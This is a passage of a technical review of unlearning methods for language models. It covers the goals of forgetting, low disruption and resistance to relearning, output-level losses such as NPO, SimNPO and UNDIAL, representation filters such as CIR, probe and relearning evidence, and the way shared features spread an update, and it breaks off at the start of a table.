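# Representation-level and logit-level unlearning in language models: collapsing shared features and contrastive separation

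## What unlearning asks for, and where in a language model it can act

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on a chosen part of its data, while keeping the rest of what it learned. The need arises for large language models when, for example, a person invokes a legal right to erasure, a publisher objects to a model reproducing its books, or a developer wants to remove hazardous knowledge before releasing the weights. Retraining from scratch without the unwanted data would achieve this, but it is too expensive to repeat for every request. Most unlearning methods therefore edit the trained model's weights, usually with a short run of further training.

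### The task and its three goals

The standard definition splits the training data in two. The forget set holds the texts whose influence should go, and the retain set holds the texts on which behaviour should stay the same. Training from scratch on the retain set alone gives a reference model, and, as Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, set it out, an unlearning algorithm should turn the original model into something that approximates this retrained one. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, write the same idea in terms of output distributions. If $p^*$ is the output distribution of the retrained model, unlearning looks for

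$$p_u = \arg\min_{p \in \mathcal{P}} \mathrm{dist}(p, p^*)$$

where $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of distributions that the method can reach and dist is some measure of the distance between two distributions.

The reference model, trained without the forget set, still scores above zero on questions about it. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one model on a collection of news articles and another on the same collection without the forget set, then asked both about the articles in the forget set. On a measure of word overlap with the right answer, where 100 is a perfect match, the model trained on the full collection scored 63.9 and the other scored 33.1. Part of an answer can often come from general knowledge or the wording of the question, so a method that drives the score to zero has gone below the target.

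For a model of commercial size, the retrained reference does not exist. Qiu and colleagues conclude that unlearning cannot be judged directly against it at that scale, so they set a looser goal that the model should no longer memorise the forget set and should keep everything else. Nobody runs the rest of a pretraining corpus through the model during unlearning, so in practice the retain set is a sample, such as some Wikipedia text, that stands in for all the knowledge worth keeping.

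Both formulations above concern behaviour, but Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, place the requirement on the weights. Their example is whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949, which a model cannot work out from general knowledge. Let $Y$ be the answer, treated as a random variable, $\theta$ the trained weights and $U$ the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the fact if and only if the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero, which means that a different answer in the training data would not have led to predictably different weights after unlearning. This requirement is stricter because a model might respond to every prompt anyone tries as if it did not know the year and still have the year stored in its weights. Ren and colleagues similarly distinguish removal from suppression, which restricts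 the output even though the model may still encode the data.

Nobody can compute that mutual information for a real model, so researchers approximate it with a relearning attack, an evaluation that briefly fine-tunes the unlearned model and checks how much of the forgotten content returns. This adds a third goal to the two that Qiu and colleagues name. Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, require a method to meet all three at once:

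- forgetting, meaning that the targeted knowledge or behaviour no longer appears;
- low disruption, meaning little unintended change on text outside the forget set;
- resistance to relearning.

Any one of these requirements is trivial to meet alone, since a model that outputs only noise has forgotten everything and one left unchanged has not been disrupted. Sondej and colleagues therefore stop every method they compare at the same amount of disruption, then measure how much the model has forgotten and how much comes back. They measure disruption as the shift in the model's predictions on ordinary Wikipedia text.

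### From tokens to logits

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model puts most of its probability on "Paris". To make this prediction, it looks up a vector for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Llama-3.1-8B, which many unlearning experiments use, has 32 layers. A token's vector at an intermediate layer is called its hidden state, or representation, at that layer.

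Each layer has two modules. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" can pick up something from "France". The MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each position by itself, with large weight matrices and a simple nonlinear function between them. Neither module overwrites the vector it receives. Leaving out some normalisation steps, each adds its output to what was already there:

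$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attention}(h), \qquad h'' = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

This running sum is the residual stream. What an early layer adds to it stays available to later layers unless one of them cancels it. A loss on hidden states can act on the whole sum or only on a single MLP's output before it is added. Work on unlearning focuses mostly on the MLPs. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (Sondej and Yang, 2025) edits only MLP weights, because earlier interpretability work located most of a model's factual knowledge there. RepSelect does the same.

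At the top of the stack the unembedding matrix $E$ turns the last hidden state into one score for every token in the vocabulary, $z = E\,h_{\text{last}}$. These scores are the logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The logit of "Paris" is the inner product of the last hidden state with one row of $E$, so the only part of the hidden state that affects it is the component along that row.

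### What one training step does to a weight matrix

Nearly all of the weights in an MLP sit in linear layers. Such a layer takes an input activation $a_t$ at token position $t$ and returns $y_t = W a_t$. To change $W$, training computes a loss $L$ and sends gradients backwards through the network. At this layer they arrive as an output gradient $g_t = \partial L / \partial y_t$ for each position, which is the direction in which the layer's output would have to move to raise the loss fastest. Since $W$ affects the loss only through the products $W a_t$, the chain rule gives

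$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \sum_t g_t a_t^{\top} = \sum_t g_t \otimes a_t$$

and a step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ subtracts $\eta$ times this matrix. An unlearning step has exactly the same form, with a loss that rewards forgetting.

The symbol $\otimes$ stands for the outer product, a table of every entry of $g$ times every entry of $a$. With $g = (1, -1)$ and $a = (2, 0, 1)$, it is the matrix with rows $(2, 0, 1)$ and $(-2, 0, -1)$. The second row is a multiple of the first, so one token contributes a matrix of rank one, and the rank of the update cannot exceed the number of tokens in the batch. Sondej and Yang add that most tokens have near-zero gradients, which makes the effective rank much lower. A weight matrix may have thousands of rows and columns, but a step on one short sentence changes it along only a few directions.

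The formula also fixes which other inputs feel the step. Give the edited layer a different token, with input activation $b$, and its output changes by

$$\Delta W\, b = -\eta \sum_t (a_t \cdot b)\, g_t$$

In the toy example, the input $b = (0, 3, 0)$ has zero inner product with $a$, so its output doesn't change, while the output for $b = (1, 0, 0)$ shifts by $-2\eta g$. An unlearning step on one sentence therefore affects every text whose activations overlap with that sentence's, even if the texts are unrelated. This suggests removing the parts of $a_t$ and $g_t$ that other texts share before multiplying the two together.

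### Three places where representations can enter

Many descriptions of unlearning methods use the word "representation", which can refer to any of three separate choices. A method can compute its loss on hidden states, it can use directions in hidden-state space to restrict the update, or an evaluator can examine the hidden states to judge whether the method worked.

Unlearning methods differ in where they apply the forgetting loss. Gradient ascent, the simplest baseline, flips the sign of the ordinary next-token loss on the forget set, so it works from the output probabilities. Its common variant, Gradient Difference, adds the normal loss on a retain set. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced RMU (Representation Misdirection for Unlearning), which instead perturbs the hidden states of forget texts in some of the layers and preserves those of retain texts. Methods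 whose forgetting loss comes from logits or probabilities are called logit-level methods. The label describes the loss, not which weights change, since the gradient flows back through the network and every trainable weight matrix on the way receives its own sum of outer products.

A filter on the update leaves the loss unchanged and removes parts of the activations and output gradients before they form $\Delta W$. CIR finds those parts through principal components, the orthogonal directions in a set of vectors ordered by how much of the variance lies along each, and projects out the leading ones. Sondej and Yang pair the filter with a loss on MLP outputs but note that it is compatible with any unlearning loss. RepSelect instead applies a related filter to the gradient of a plain negated cross-entropy, which is a loss on the model's output. RepSelect therefore has a logit-level loss, but its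 filter makes it a representation-level method.

| Method | Forgetting loss computed on | Filter on the directions of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | Output probabilities | None |
| RMU | Hidden states | None |
| CIR | MLP outputs | Removes common directions from activations and output gradients |
| RepSelect | Output probabilities | Damps common directions in the weight gradient |

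Two methods can use the same mathematics but apply it in different places. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) proposes MCU, which, like CIR, relies on principal components. MCU steers the change in the representations towards minor components, whereas CIR filters the parameter update, so the paper describes the two as acting "at different levels". Labels in the literature are not a reliable guide to where a method acts. Sondej and colleagues, for instance, list UNDIAL among the representation-level methods, although they describe it as working through logit distillation, which puts its loss on the output.

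Where an evaluator measures success is a separate choice from the method. Evaluators commonly score the model's answers to questions, but they can also use a linear probe, a small classifier that tries to read the answer off the hidden states. Deeb and Roger consider both insufficient, because outputs show only the model's propensity to use the knowledge, and probes can find information in the activations but are too weak to detect what remains in the weights. In their example, probes on RMU models fail to reach high accuracy, yet jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, still extract the supposedly missing knowledge from the same models. A method with a loss on hidden states can evidently pass a test on hidden states without removing much of the knowledge. Retraining the model before scoring its answers is a harder test, but Deeb and Roger concede that it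 gives no guarantee either, since retraining on some facts might not bring back the others if a method hid each fact in a different part of the network.

### The benchmarks, and the trouble with inserted knowledge

Four benchmarks supply most of the data for the methods above, and they differ in where the target knowledge comes from.

TOFU and MUSE first fine-tune models on the material to be forgotten. For *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, and fine-tuned models on all of them. The task is to forget 1, 5 or 10% of the authors. Forgetting is scored with a statistical test of whether the unlearned model can be distinguished, on the forget set, from a reference model fine-tuned only on the retained authors. For MUSE, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned base models on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books, which those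 models had not seen. MUSE also uses a reference model trained without the forget set, and it grades methods on six criteria, including verbatim recall, factual recall, traces that reveal the forget set's presence in training, and utility on retained material.

WMDP and RWKU target knowledge that the model picked up in pretraining. WMDP uses expert-written multiple-choice questions as a proxy for hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. In the usual set-up, which *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) follows, the forget set is papers and documents from the domain, the retain set is Wikipedia text, and unlearning runs directly on the pretrained model. For *RWKU*, Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) chose 200 famous people as targets and kept only test questions that an existing model answered correctly. They supply no forget or retain corpus for the unlearning itself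 because, they argue, finding every training text behind a piece of knowledge is infeasible. They also include over 11,000 questions about neighbouring topics to detect unintended loss of related knowledge.

An experimenter who inserts the knowledge knows exactly which texts taught the model the fact, and can train the reference model with one more fine-tuning run instead of one more pretraining run. Maini and colleagues also argue that inserted knowledge is closer to the realistic case, a private individual who appears in a single web page, than knowledge about a celebrity who appears in thousands.

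Deeb and Roger found a reason for doubt. They fine-tuned a model on random names paired with random birth years, applied three unlearning methods, retrained the result on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on that last fifth divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. For knowledge from pretraining, the recovery rate exceeded 88% with every method. For the inserted birth years, it was below 35% with two of the three methods, Gradient Difference and training on random wrong answers. That is not far above the floor, since a model that had never seen the birth years reached at most 31.2% accuracy after such retraining.

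Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. If so, gradient ascent could remove a fact inserted by fine-tuning and leave nothing for an attacker to recover. Pretraining would embed a fact more deeply, so the same method would only hide it. Tests on inserted facts would then overestimate robustness on pretrained knowledge, which is the case that matters, and Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained knowledge as well.

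The evidence for this is thin, as they acknowledge. It comes from one dataset, and the third method, RMU, still showed a high recovery rate on it, so testing on inserted facts does not make every method look robust. Unlike pretrained facts, random birthdays also have no connection to anything else the model has learned, and that alone might make them easier to remove cleanly. Still, the gap is large, and Sondej and colleagues left TOFU and MUSE out of their tests of RepSelect because of it. But of the four benchmarks, only those two come with a model trained without the forget set, so the comparison that defines the task is available only where the robustness figures are least trustworthy.

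## Losses on the model's output, and what they leave in the hidden states

Gradient ascent and Gradient Difference score a forget text only by the probability that the model gives it. NPO, SimNPO and UNDIAL also work on the output, but were designed to do the same job with less damage. The differences between these losses affect how stable training is much more than they affect whether the fact is still inside the model, because each forgetting loss depends only on the logits.

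### From Gradient Difference to UNDIAL

Let $x$ be a prompt, $y$ its answer and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to the whole answer. Gradient Difference minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GradDiff}} = \mathbb{E}_f\left[\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_r\left[-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

where $\mathbb{E}_f$ and $\mathbb{E}_r$ are averages over the forget set and the retain set. The first term is gradient ascent, and the second, with weight $\lambda$, supplies the protection for other knowledge that gradient ascent lacks.

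The forget term still has no lower bound because it is a logarithm, which can fall to minus infinity. Training therefore keeps lowering it long after the model has lost the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, ran gradient ascent alone on TOFU. The model's utility quickly dropped to zero and its answers turned to gibberish. The forgetting score improved only briefly before it fell too. They call this failure catastrophic collapse.

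Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), adapts a method that trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. NPO keeps only the rejected answer, which here is the one to forget. Let $r = p_\theta(y \mid x) / p_0(y \mid x)$ be the answer's probability now, divided by its probability under the original model. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

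with a constant $\beta > 0$, and it cannot go below zero. Its gradient on each example is the gradient-ascent gradient times a weight

$$w = \frac{2 r^{\beta}}{1 + r^{\beta}}$$

At the start $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so the first step is the same as in gradient ascent. With $\beta = 1$, once the answer's probability has fallen to a hundredth of its original value, $w$ is about 0.02 and the example barely affects the update. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $w$ goes to 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent does.

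SimNPO removes the original model from the formula. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, blame NPO's shortcomings on a bias that comes from comparing against it. The weight $w$ shows one way this can happen. Every example starts at $w = 1$, whether the model knew the answer by heart or barely at all. The ratio $r$ is also a product over tokens, so it shrinks faster for a long answer than for a short one. SimNPO replaces $r$ with $\bar{p}$, the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Rearranged from the version in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026), the loss is

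$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\, \mathbb{E}_f\left[\log\left(1 + e^{\gamma}\, \bar{p}^{\,\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\gamma$ is a margin. An example's weight now depends on how probable its answer still is per token, so well-memorised answers get more of the update.

It's less clear how much this helps in practice. Fan and colleagues report that SimNPO outperformed NPO on TOFU, MUSE and WMDP. In *TULIP*, Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026) later ran both methods on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B and scored forgetting by the p-value of the test against the reference model, where higher is better. With 5% of the authors to forget, NPO averaged 0.24 and SimNPO 0.04, and with 10% both scored 0.00. NPO's standard deviation at 5% was 0.17 over three runs, so the ranking is uncertain. But the zeros at 10% are hard to reconcile with the reasonable results Zhang and colleagues had reported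 for NPO-based methods when forgetting half of TOFU.

UNDIAL appeared before NPO and SimNPO, but it deals with a weakness that both still have, which is that neither specifies what the model should predict in place of the answer. Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *UNDIAL*, take the original model's logits $z_0$ and subtract a constant $c$ from the logit of the token $t$ to be forgotten:

$$q = \mathrm{softmax}(z_0 - c\, e_t)$$

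Here $e_t$ is a vector with a 1 at position $t$ and zeros elsewhere. Dong and colleagues then train the model to reproduce $q$ by minimizing the cross-entropy between $q$ and the model's distribution. Suppose "Paris" starts at a probability of 0.9 and "Lyon" at 0.02. With $c = 5$, the target for "Paris" is about 0.06 and the target for "Lyon" about 0.19, and the tokens other than "Paris" keep their relative order. Once the model reaches this distribution, the gradient is zero, so training stops changing the model. They credit the fixed target with smoother convergence and less risk of unlearning too much.

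### What the gradient contains

For a single target token $t$, the ordinary training loss is $\ell = -\log p_t$. Writing out the softmax gives

$$\ell = -z_t + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

Its derivative with respect to $z_i$ is $p_i$, minus 1 if $i$ is the target. As a vector,

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z} = p - e_t$$

which is the predicted probabilities minus the target. Gradient ascent flips the sign.

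Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.9, "Lyon" 0.06 and "Rome" 0.04. The entry for "Paris" in the flipped gradient is 0.1, so the first step lowers its logit only a little. Once the probability of "Paris" has fallen to 0.01, the entry is 0.99. Each step now lowers the logit about ten times as much, even though there is almost nothing left to forget, and the steps stay near that size. Zhang and colleagues use the same calculation on a linear classifier to explain that the collapse is so quick because each step on an example the model has already forgotten still moves the weights by a constant amount.

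| Method | Gradient of the forgetting loss at the logits | Where it fades |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | $e_t - p$ | Nowhere on the way down; it grows as the answer becomes less probable |
| NPO | $w\,(e_t - p)$ | Where the answer is far less probable than it was originally |
| SimNPO | $e_t - p$ times a weight that depends on $\bar{p}$ | Where the answer's tokens are improbable on average |
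| UNDIAL | $p - q$ | Where the prediction equals the target $q$ |

One step further back is the last hidden state. Since $z = E\,h_{\text{last}}$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_{\text{last}}} = E^{\top}(p - e_t) = \sum_i p_i E_i - E_t$$

where $E_i$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $i$. Gradient ascent therefore moves the last hidden state away from the row for "Paris" and towards the average row, weighted by what the model currently predicts. Neither France nor the relation "capital of" appears in this expression. If "The Louvre is in the city of" led to the same predicted distribution, the gradient at this point would be identical. The two facts only come apart further down, as the gradient passes back through layers whose activations differ between the two sentences.

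### Many changes, one loss

Sondej and Yang list several ways to lower the loss by making "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is". A model could forget that Paris is the capital of France, what "capital" means, or that "is" should be followed by an answer.

The size of this freedom follows from the last formula. For a small change $\Delta h$ in the last hidden state,

$$\Delta \log p_t \approx \Big(E_t - \sum_i p_i E_i\Big) \cdot \Delta h$$

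The right-hand side is a single number, while $\Delta h$ has thousands of components. To first order, any part of the change at right angles to the vector in brackets does not affect the answer's probability. Many different weight changes can produce the same $\Delta h$.

A toy example shows which solution training reaches. Suppose the logit of "Paris" is $w_1 a_1 + w_2 a_2$, where $a_1 = 1$ is the activation of a feature specific to France's capital and $a_2 = 3$ is that of a general feature for "a city name comes next". Cutting $w_1$ by 10 would lower the logit by 10 and leave the general feature's weight unchanged. A gradient step instead changes each weight in proportion to its activation. To lower the logit by 10, it cuts $w_1$ by 1 and $w_2$ by 3, so nine tenths of the reduction comes from the general feature. Both solutions give the same loss on this prompt. Training reaches the second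 because gradient steps lower the logit with the smallest change in the weights.

A retain loss discourages changes that damage the general feature, since they would raise the loss on other sentences about cities. But it doesn't rule out a change late in the network. One of the last MLPs could add a vector to the residual stream that cancels the "Paris" component whenever the prompt is about the French capital. This would lower the forget loss without raising the retain loss, and leave every hidden state below that MLP unchanged.

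Delta-unlearning takes this to the limit. It belongs to a family of methods which, as Ren and colleagues describe it, use assistant models to subtract from or offset the main model's logits at inference:

$$z'(x) = z(x) + \delta(x)$$

The main model's weights don't change. A good enough offset could achieve low values on any of the forgetting losses above, and on retain losses on the output, while leaving every hidden state the same. Anyone who has the weights can leave out $\delta$. A low logit-level loss therefore can't, by itself, be evidence that anything inside the main model has changed. This doesn't show what NPO does to a real network, where the weights do change.

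Researchers disagree about whether logit-level methods remove knowledge or only suppress it. Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods intended to remove knowledge, and RMU as one intended to suppress it. Kim and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They hold that methods applied to the output may change a model's output without removing the underlying knowledge, while methods applied to hidden states target the knowledge itself. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Ren and colleagues classify methods by intention and also discuss recent findings that many of the removal methods behave like suppression in practice. Only experiments can determine whether a given method removes knowledge or suppresses it.

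### The answer forms before the output

Kim and colleagues tested whether a model needs the layers near its output to retrieve a fact or only to output it. They fine-tuned one Llama-3.1-8B on all of TOFU's invented authors, and a reference model on all but the 5% to be forgotten. They gave the reference model a question about a forgotten author, together with the correct answer up to some token, and had it predict the next token. At one layer, and only at the last position, they replaced its hidden state with the corresponding vector from the first model. The reference model's remaining layers then computed the prediction from that vector.

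The reference model predicted 61% of the answer tokens correctly without the graft and 100% with it. Its training data did not include these authors, so the single grafted vector must have supplied the information it lacked.

Earlier experiments of this type couldn't establish as much. In one, researchers disrupted a model's processing of "The Space Needle is located in" and restored hidden states from a clean run to see which ones brought back "Seattle". But the receiving model had already learned where the Space Needle is, so its later layers might have supplied the answer themselves, which isn't possible in the TOFU version.

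The 100% means little without the depth, though. A graft after the last layer would succeed almost trivially, because only a normalisation step and the unembedding would remain. Kim and colleagues therefore look for the earliest layer from which the graft works at that layer and at every later one. They find that the answer is complete at an intermediate layer, and that the depth of this layer varies widely from one input to the next. (Their own unlearning method, TULIP, uses an estimate of this depth to decide where to apply its loss.)

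The grafted vectors came from a model before any unlearning. The experiment therefore shows that at some stage the hidden state already contains the answer and the remaining layers only decode it, so damage to the decoding alone could stop the model from giving the answer. It doesn't show that NPO or Gradient Difference works that way. Testing that would require grafting vectors from a model after unlearning with these methods.

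Kim and colleagues give examples of what such models write. Asked for the full name of an invented geology author from Karachi, the original model answers "The author's full name is Hina Ameen". After SimNPO, the model starts with a different phrase but gives the same name, and after NPO it runs the name together as "HinaAmeen". In their explanation, these losses suppress the tokens of one particular answer, so the model can still state the fact in a sentence that starts differently. This is plausible, but the examples are selected. RMU, whose loss is on hidden states, also gives the name in full, and for another invented author both NPO and SimNPO give the same wrong name as the reference model.

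### What a probe finds after unlearning

The most careful measurements with probes come from image classifiers. In *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning*, Habbati, Merlo and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-18, a standard convolutional network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They then made it forget one class at a time using a loss on the output, training on random wrong labels for that class with a retain loss for the other nine. Judged by its output, the network forgot the class completely, with accuracy on it falling to 0%.

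They next froze the network and trained a linear probe on its features. The probe recognised 98.0% of the images from the forgotten class, but it also reached 91.8% on a network retrained without that class. Features that separate cats from trucks evidently help to identify frogs, even in a network that has never seen one. The gap of about six points is therefore a better measure of what unlearning left behind than the 98.0% alone. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred finer classes, the figures were 92.5% and 87.4%.

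A second test uses only five labelled images. It averages their features and assigns new images to the nearest class average. On CIFAR-10, it recovered 93.2% of the forgotten class in the unlearned network and 41.5% in the retrained one, a far larger gap than in the first test. On CIFAR-100, it recovered 25.5% in both. Habbati and colleagues attribute this to overlap between the fine-grained classes, which makes the test too noisy, so they rely on the linear probe for CIFAR-100.

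Habbati and colleagues also cite earlier work by Gao and colleagues, who found that several other unlearning methods leave class information easy to recover with a linear probe. All of these results come from deleting whole classes from an image classifier, and Habbati and colleagues caution that transformers may behave differently. For language models, the probe results that Deeb and Roger discuss are for RMU, which is not a logit-level method.

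### Recall without recognition, and the reverse

The evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. While developing CIR, Sondej and Yang tried several forgetting losses on the logits, including negated cross-entropy, a loss that aimed at a more uniform prediction, and one of their own that lowered the answer token's logit directly and stopped at zero. Their own loss worked best. It strongly prevented the model from recalling the answer, but the model could still recognise it among multiple-choice options. When they switched to losses on intermediate representations, the model lost both abilities.

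The gradient may explain this. An unlearning loss on "The capital of France is Paris" pushes the last hidden state away from the output matrix's row for "Paris". When the model answers a multiple-choice question with a letter, it uses the rows for "A", "B", "C" and "D", which the loss did not target. If the link between France and Paris survives in the middle layers, the model can still use it to compare the options.

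Sondej and Yang give no numbers for the comparison, and other results show that the gap isn't inevitable. Kim and colleagues unlearned from whole documents in the WMDP domains and tested the models on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 25%. On cybersecurity, SimNPO lowered accuracy from 42.7% to 26.8% and Gradient Difference lowered it to 27.7%, compared with 34.9% for RMU. On biology, where accuracy started at 64.7%, RMU lowered it the most, to 45.2%, compared with 46.0% for SimNPO and 49.8% for Gradient Difference.

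So a loss on the output can also destroy recognition. One likely reason for the difference is that Sondej and Yang's forget set had only a few short sentences per fact, written to contain little else. Documents contain the whole vocabulary of a field, and lowering the probability of all of it damages more of the model's understanding of that field. General ability also fell in the cybersecurity runs. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, dropped from 58.8% to 56.3% with SimNPO and to 55.9% with Gradient Difference.

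### Perfect outputs, fast relearning

The problem may only be that these losses train the model toward the wrong output. Gradient ascent trains it toward an absurd one, and even UNDIAL's target is a guess at what a model without the fact would predict. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested this by training toward the best possible target, the actual predictions of a model that never saw the forget data.

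The researchers built their own models to control what each one learned. In one setting, they pretrained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a reference model of the same design on the English alone. The goal was to make the first model forget Korean. In the other setting, the models were to keep addition and subtraction but forget multiplication and division.

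The team then trained the original model to match the reference model's predictions on the retain and forget texts, until the divergence between the two models' predictions approached zero. They trained a randomly initialised network in the same way. Finally, they ran 500-step relearning attacks with the forget data, at several learning rates, on these two trained models and the reference model.

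The converted original model relearned quickly at every learning rate, while the model that started from random weights relearned at close to the reference model's pace. Both had trained on the same targets and matched them closely, so the difference must come from their starting weights. The converted original model had kept some of what it had learned about Korean or multiplication, even though it imitated almost perfectly a model that had learned neither.

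This is the strongest evidence in the section, because a badly chosen target can't explain the result. If training on the true predictions of a reference model isn't enough, refining NPO's weighting further probably won't be either. But the models are tiny, and forgetting a language or an arithmetic operation is a much larger change than forgetting one capital city. A divergence near zero on a sample of texts also doesn't guarantee identical predictions on all texts. Finally, fast relearning shows that something remains in the weights, but not whether the hidden states still express it. The old weights might be a better starting point for relearning Korean even if no Korean could be detected in the model's activations before the attack.

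The control also clears the output loss of part of the blame, because the same loss produced a robust model when it started from random weights. Lee and colleagues turned this into a method. They first unlearn with an ordinary technique, then train a fresh network to copy the result. The copy keeps the wanted behaviour and relearns much more slowly than the model it was copying. A cheaper version, UNDO, only damages the unlearned weights partway:

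$$\theta' = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta + \alpha \beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ is its scale, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model is removed. Training the noised model on the unlearned model's outputs then repairs the damage. More noise made the model more resistant to relearning but required more compute. At its strongest setting on the synthetic tasks, UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on filtered data with 60 to 80% of the compute. In the more realistic test, on WMDP with a two-billion-parameter model, it scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average. Other methods reached a similar trade-off between robustness and retained ability in that test.

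### The objection that the gradient reaches every layer

One can object that all this talk of "output losses" overlooks the gradient's path back through the network. If $J_k$ is the matrix of derivatives of the last hidden state with respect to the hidden state at layer $k$, the gradient there is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_k} = J_k^{\top} E^{\top}(p - e_t)$$

In a model with a residual stream, the gradient of a logit-level loss with respect to the hidden states is usually sizeable, because the stream's additions let it pass straight back to earlier layers. A logit-level method therefore changes the hidden states as well as the output.

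Habbati and colleagues directly tested whether the change removes the information. In their network, about 92% of the squared gradient of the forget loss on CIFAR-10 fell on the later layers and the classifier head, so information about the class might remain because the early layers hardly change. To check this, they froze the last block and the head, which forced the whole update into the earlier layers.

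With the head frozen, the network still forgot at the output, with an accuracy of 0 to 4% on the forgotten class. On CIFAR-10, however, the probe still recognised 96.8% of the class's images, against 98.0% after the usual update and 91.8% after retraining. Since the head couldn't change, the loss must have changed the representations, enough for the head to misclassify the images but not enough to make the class hard to separate.

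On CIFAR-100, the recovery rate in the five-image test was 67.9% before unlearning. The usual updates, concentrated in the late layers, reduced it to about the level of the retrained network. Although this is a large change in the geometry of the hidden states, the linear probe still scored five points above the retrained network. Habbati and colleagues conclude that no placement of a logit-level update erases the class. This holds for their network and random-label loss but is too broad as a general rule.

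Output losses sometimes seem to remove the information they target. Gradient Difference seemed to remove the birth years that Deeb and Roger had inserted, but not facts learned in pretraining. A loss on the output is compatible with both results, so which one occurs must also depend on the starting weights, the training data and the path of the optimiser.

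## How shared features spread an update to knowledge meant to be kept

Updating a layer to make a model forget one fact also changes that layer's output for every text whose activations overlap with those of the forgotten sentence. The change does harm only if it moves the output in a direction that matters for the other text's answer. Together, these two conditions give a short formula for how much an update on one fact affects another.

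### The product of two cosines

Take two facts, and suppose that for each of them a single token position supplies nearly all of the gradient at one weight matrix. The gradients of the two ordinary training losses $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are then

$$G_1 = g_1 \otimes a_1, \qquad G_2 = g_2 \otimes a_2$$

Gradient ascent on the first fact adds $\eta G_1$ to the weights. For a small step, the change in a loss is the sum, over all weights, of the loss's gradient times the change in the weight. Therefore

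$$\Delta \ell_1 \approx \eta\, \lVert G_1 \rVert^2, \qquad \Delta \ell_2 \approx \eta\, \langle G_1, G_2 \rangle$$

where $\langle G_1, G_2 \rangle$ multiplies matching entries of the two matrices and adds up the results. If the two matrices have the same overall size, the ratio $\Delta \ell_2 / \Delta \ell_1$ is the cosine of the angle between them. Because both matrices are outer products, the sum splits into two factors:

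$$\langle G_1, G_2 \rangle = \sum_{i,j} g_{1,i}\, a_{1,j}\, g_{2,i}\, a_{2,j} = (g_1 \cdot g_2)(a_1 \cdot a_2)$$

The size of each matrix splits in the same way, into $\lVert g \rVert \lVert a \rVert$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\cos(G_1, G_2) = \cos(g_1, g_2)\,\cos(a_1, a_2)$$

Suppose the activation for "The capital of France is" is $(3, 1, 0)$ and the one for "The capital of Spain is" is $(3, 0, 1)$. The first entry stands for a feature that both sentences share, such as "this is a question about a capital", and the other two stand for France and Spain. The inner product is 9 and each vector has length $\sqrt{10}$, so the cosine is 0.9. If the output gradients are equal, a step that raises the loss on "Paris" raises the loss on "Madrid" 90% as much. All of the overlap comes from the shared feature, and the cosine is high because that feature is three times as strong as the specific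 ones.

Collapse removes common directions before the update. Removing the shared entry here would leave the vectors $(0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1)$, which have a cosine of zero. But even in this small example, the filtered update needs a step ten times as large to have the same effect on "Paris", because the France feature accounts for only 1 of the 10 units in $a_1 \cdot a_1$.

Two facts can have nearly identical activations and still interfere little if their gradients point in different directions. With a gradient cosine of 0.5, the 90% in the example falls to 45%. When several tokens contribute to each update, the overlap is a sum over all pairs of positions, and the cosine between the full updates is generally no longer the product of an activation cosine and a gradient cosine. Each term in the sum is still an inner product of activations times an inner product of gradients.

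### France, Spain and five languages

Sondej and Yang measured this overlap in Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They computed the update that would make "Paris" less likely after "The capital of France is", then took its cosine with the corresponding update for each of a range of other sentences. The loss included only the answer tokens. For "The capital of Spain is Madrid" the cosine was 0.84, so by this measure, unlearning the French capital affects the Spanish one 84% as strongly as the French one.

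| Sentence | Overlap with the update for "The capital of France is Paris" |
|---|---|
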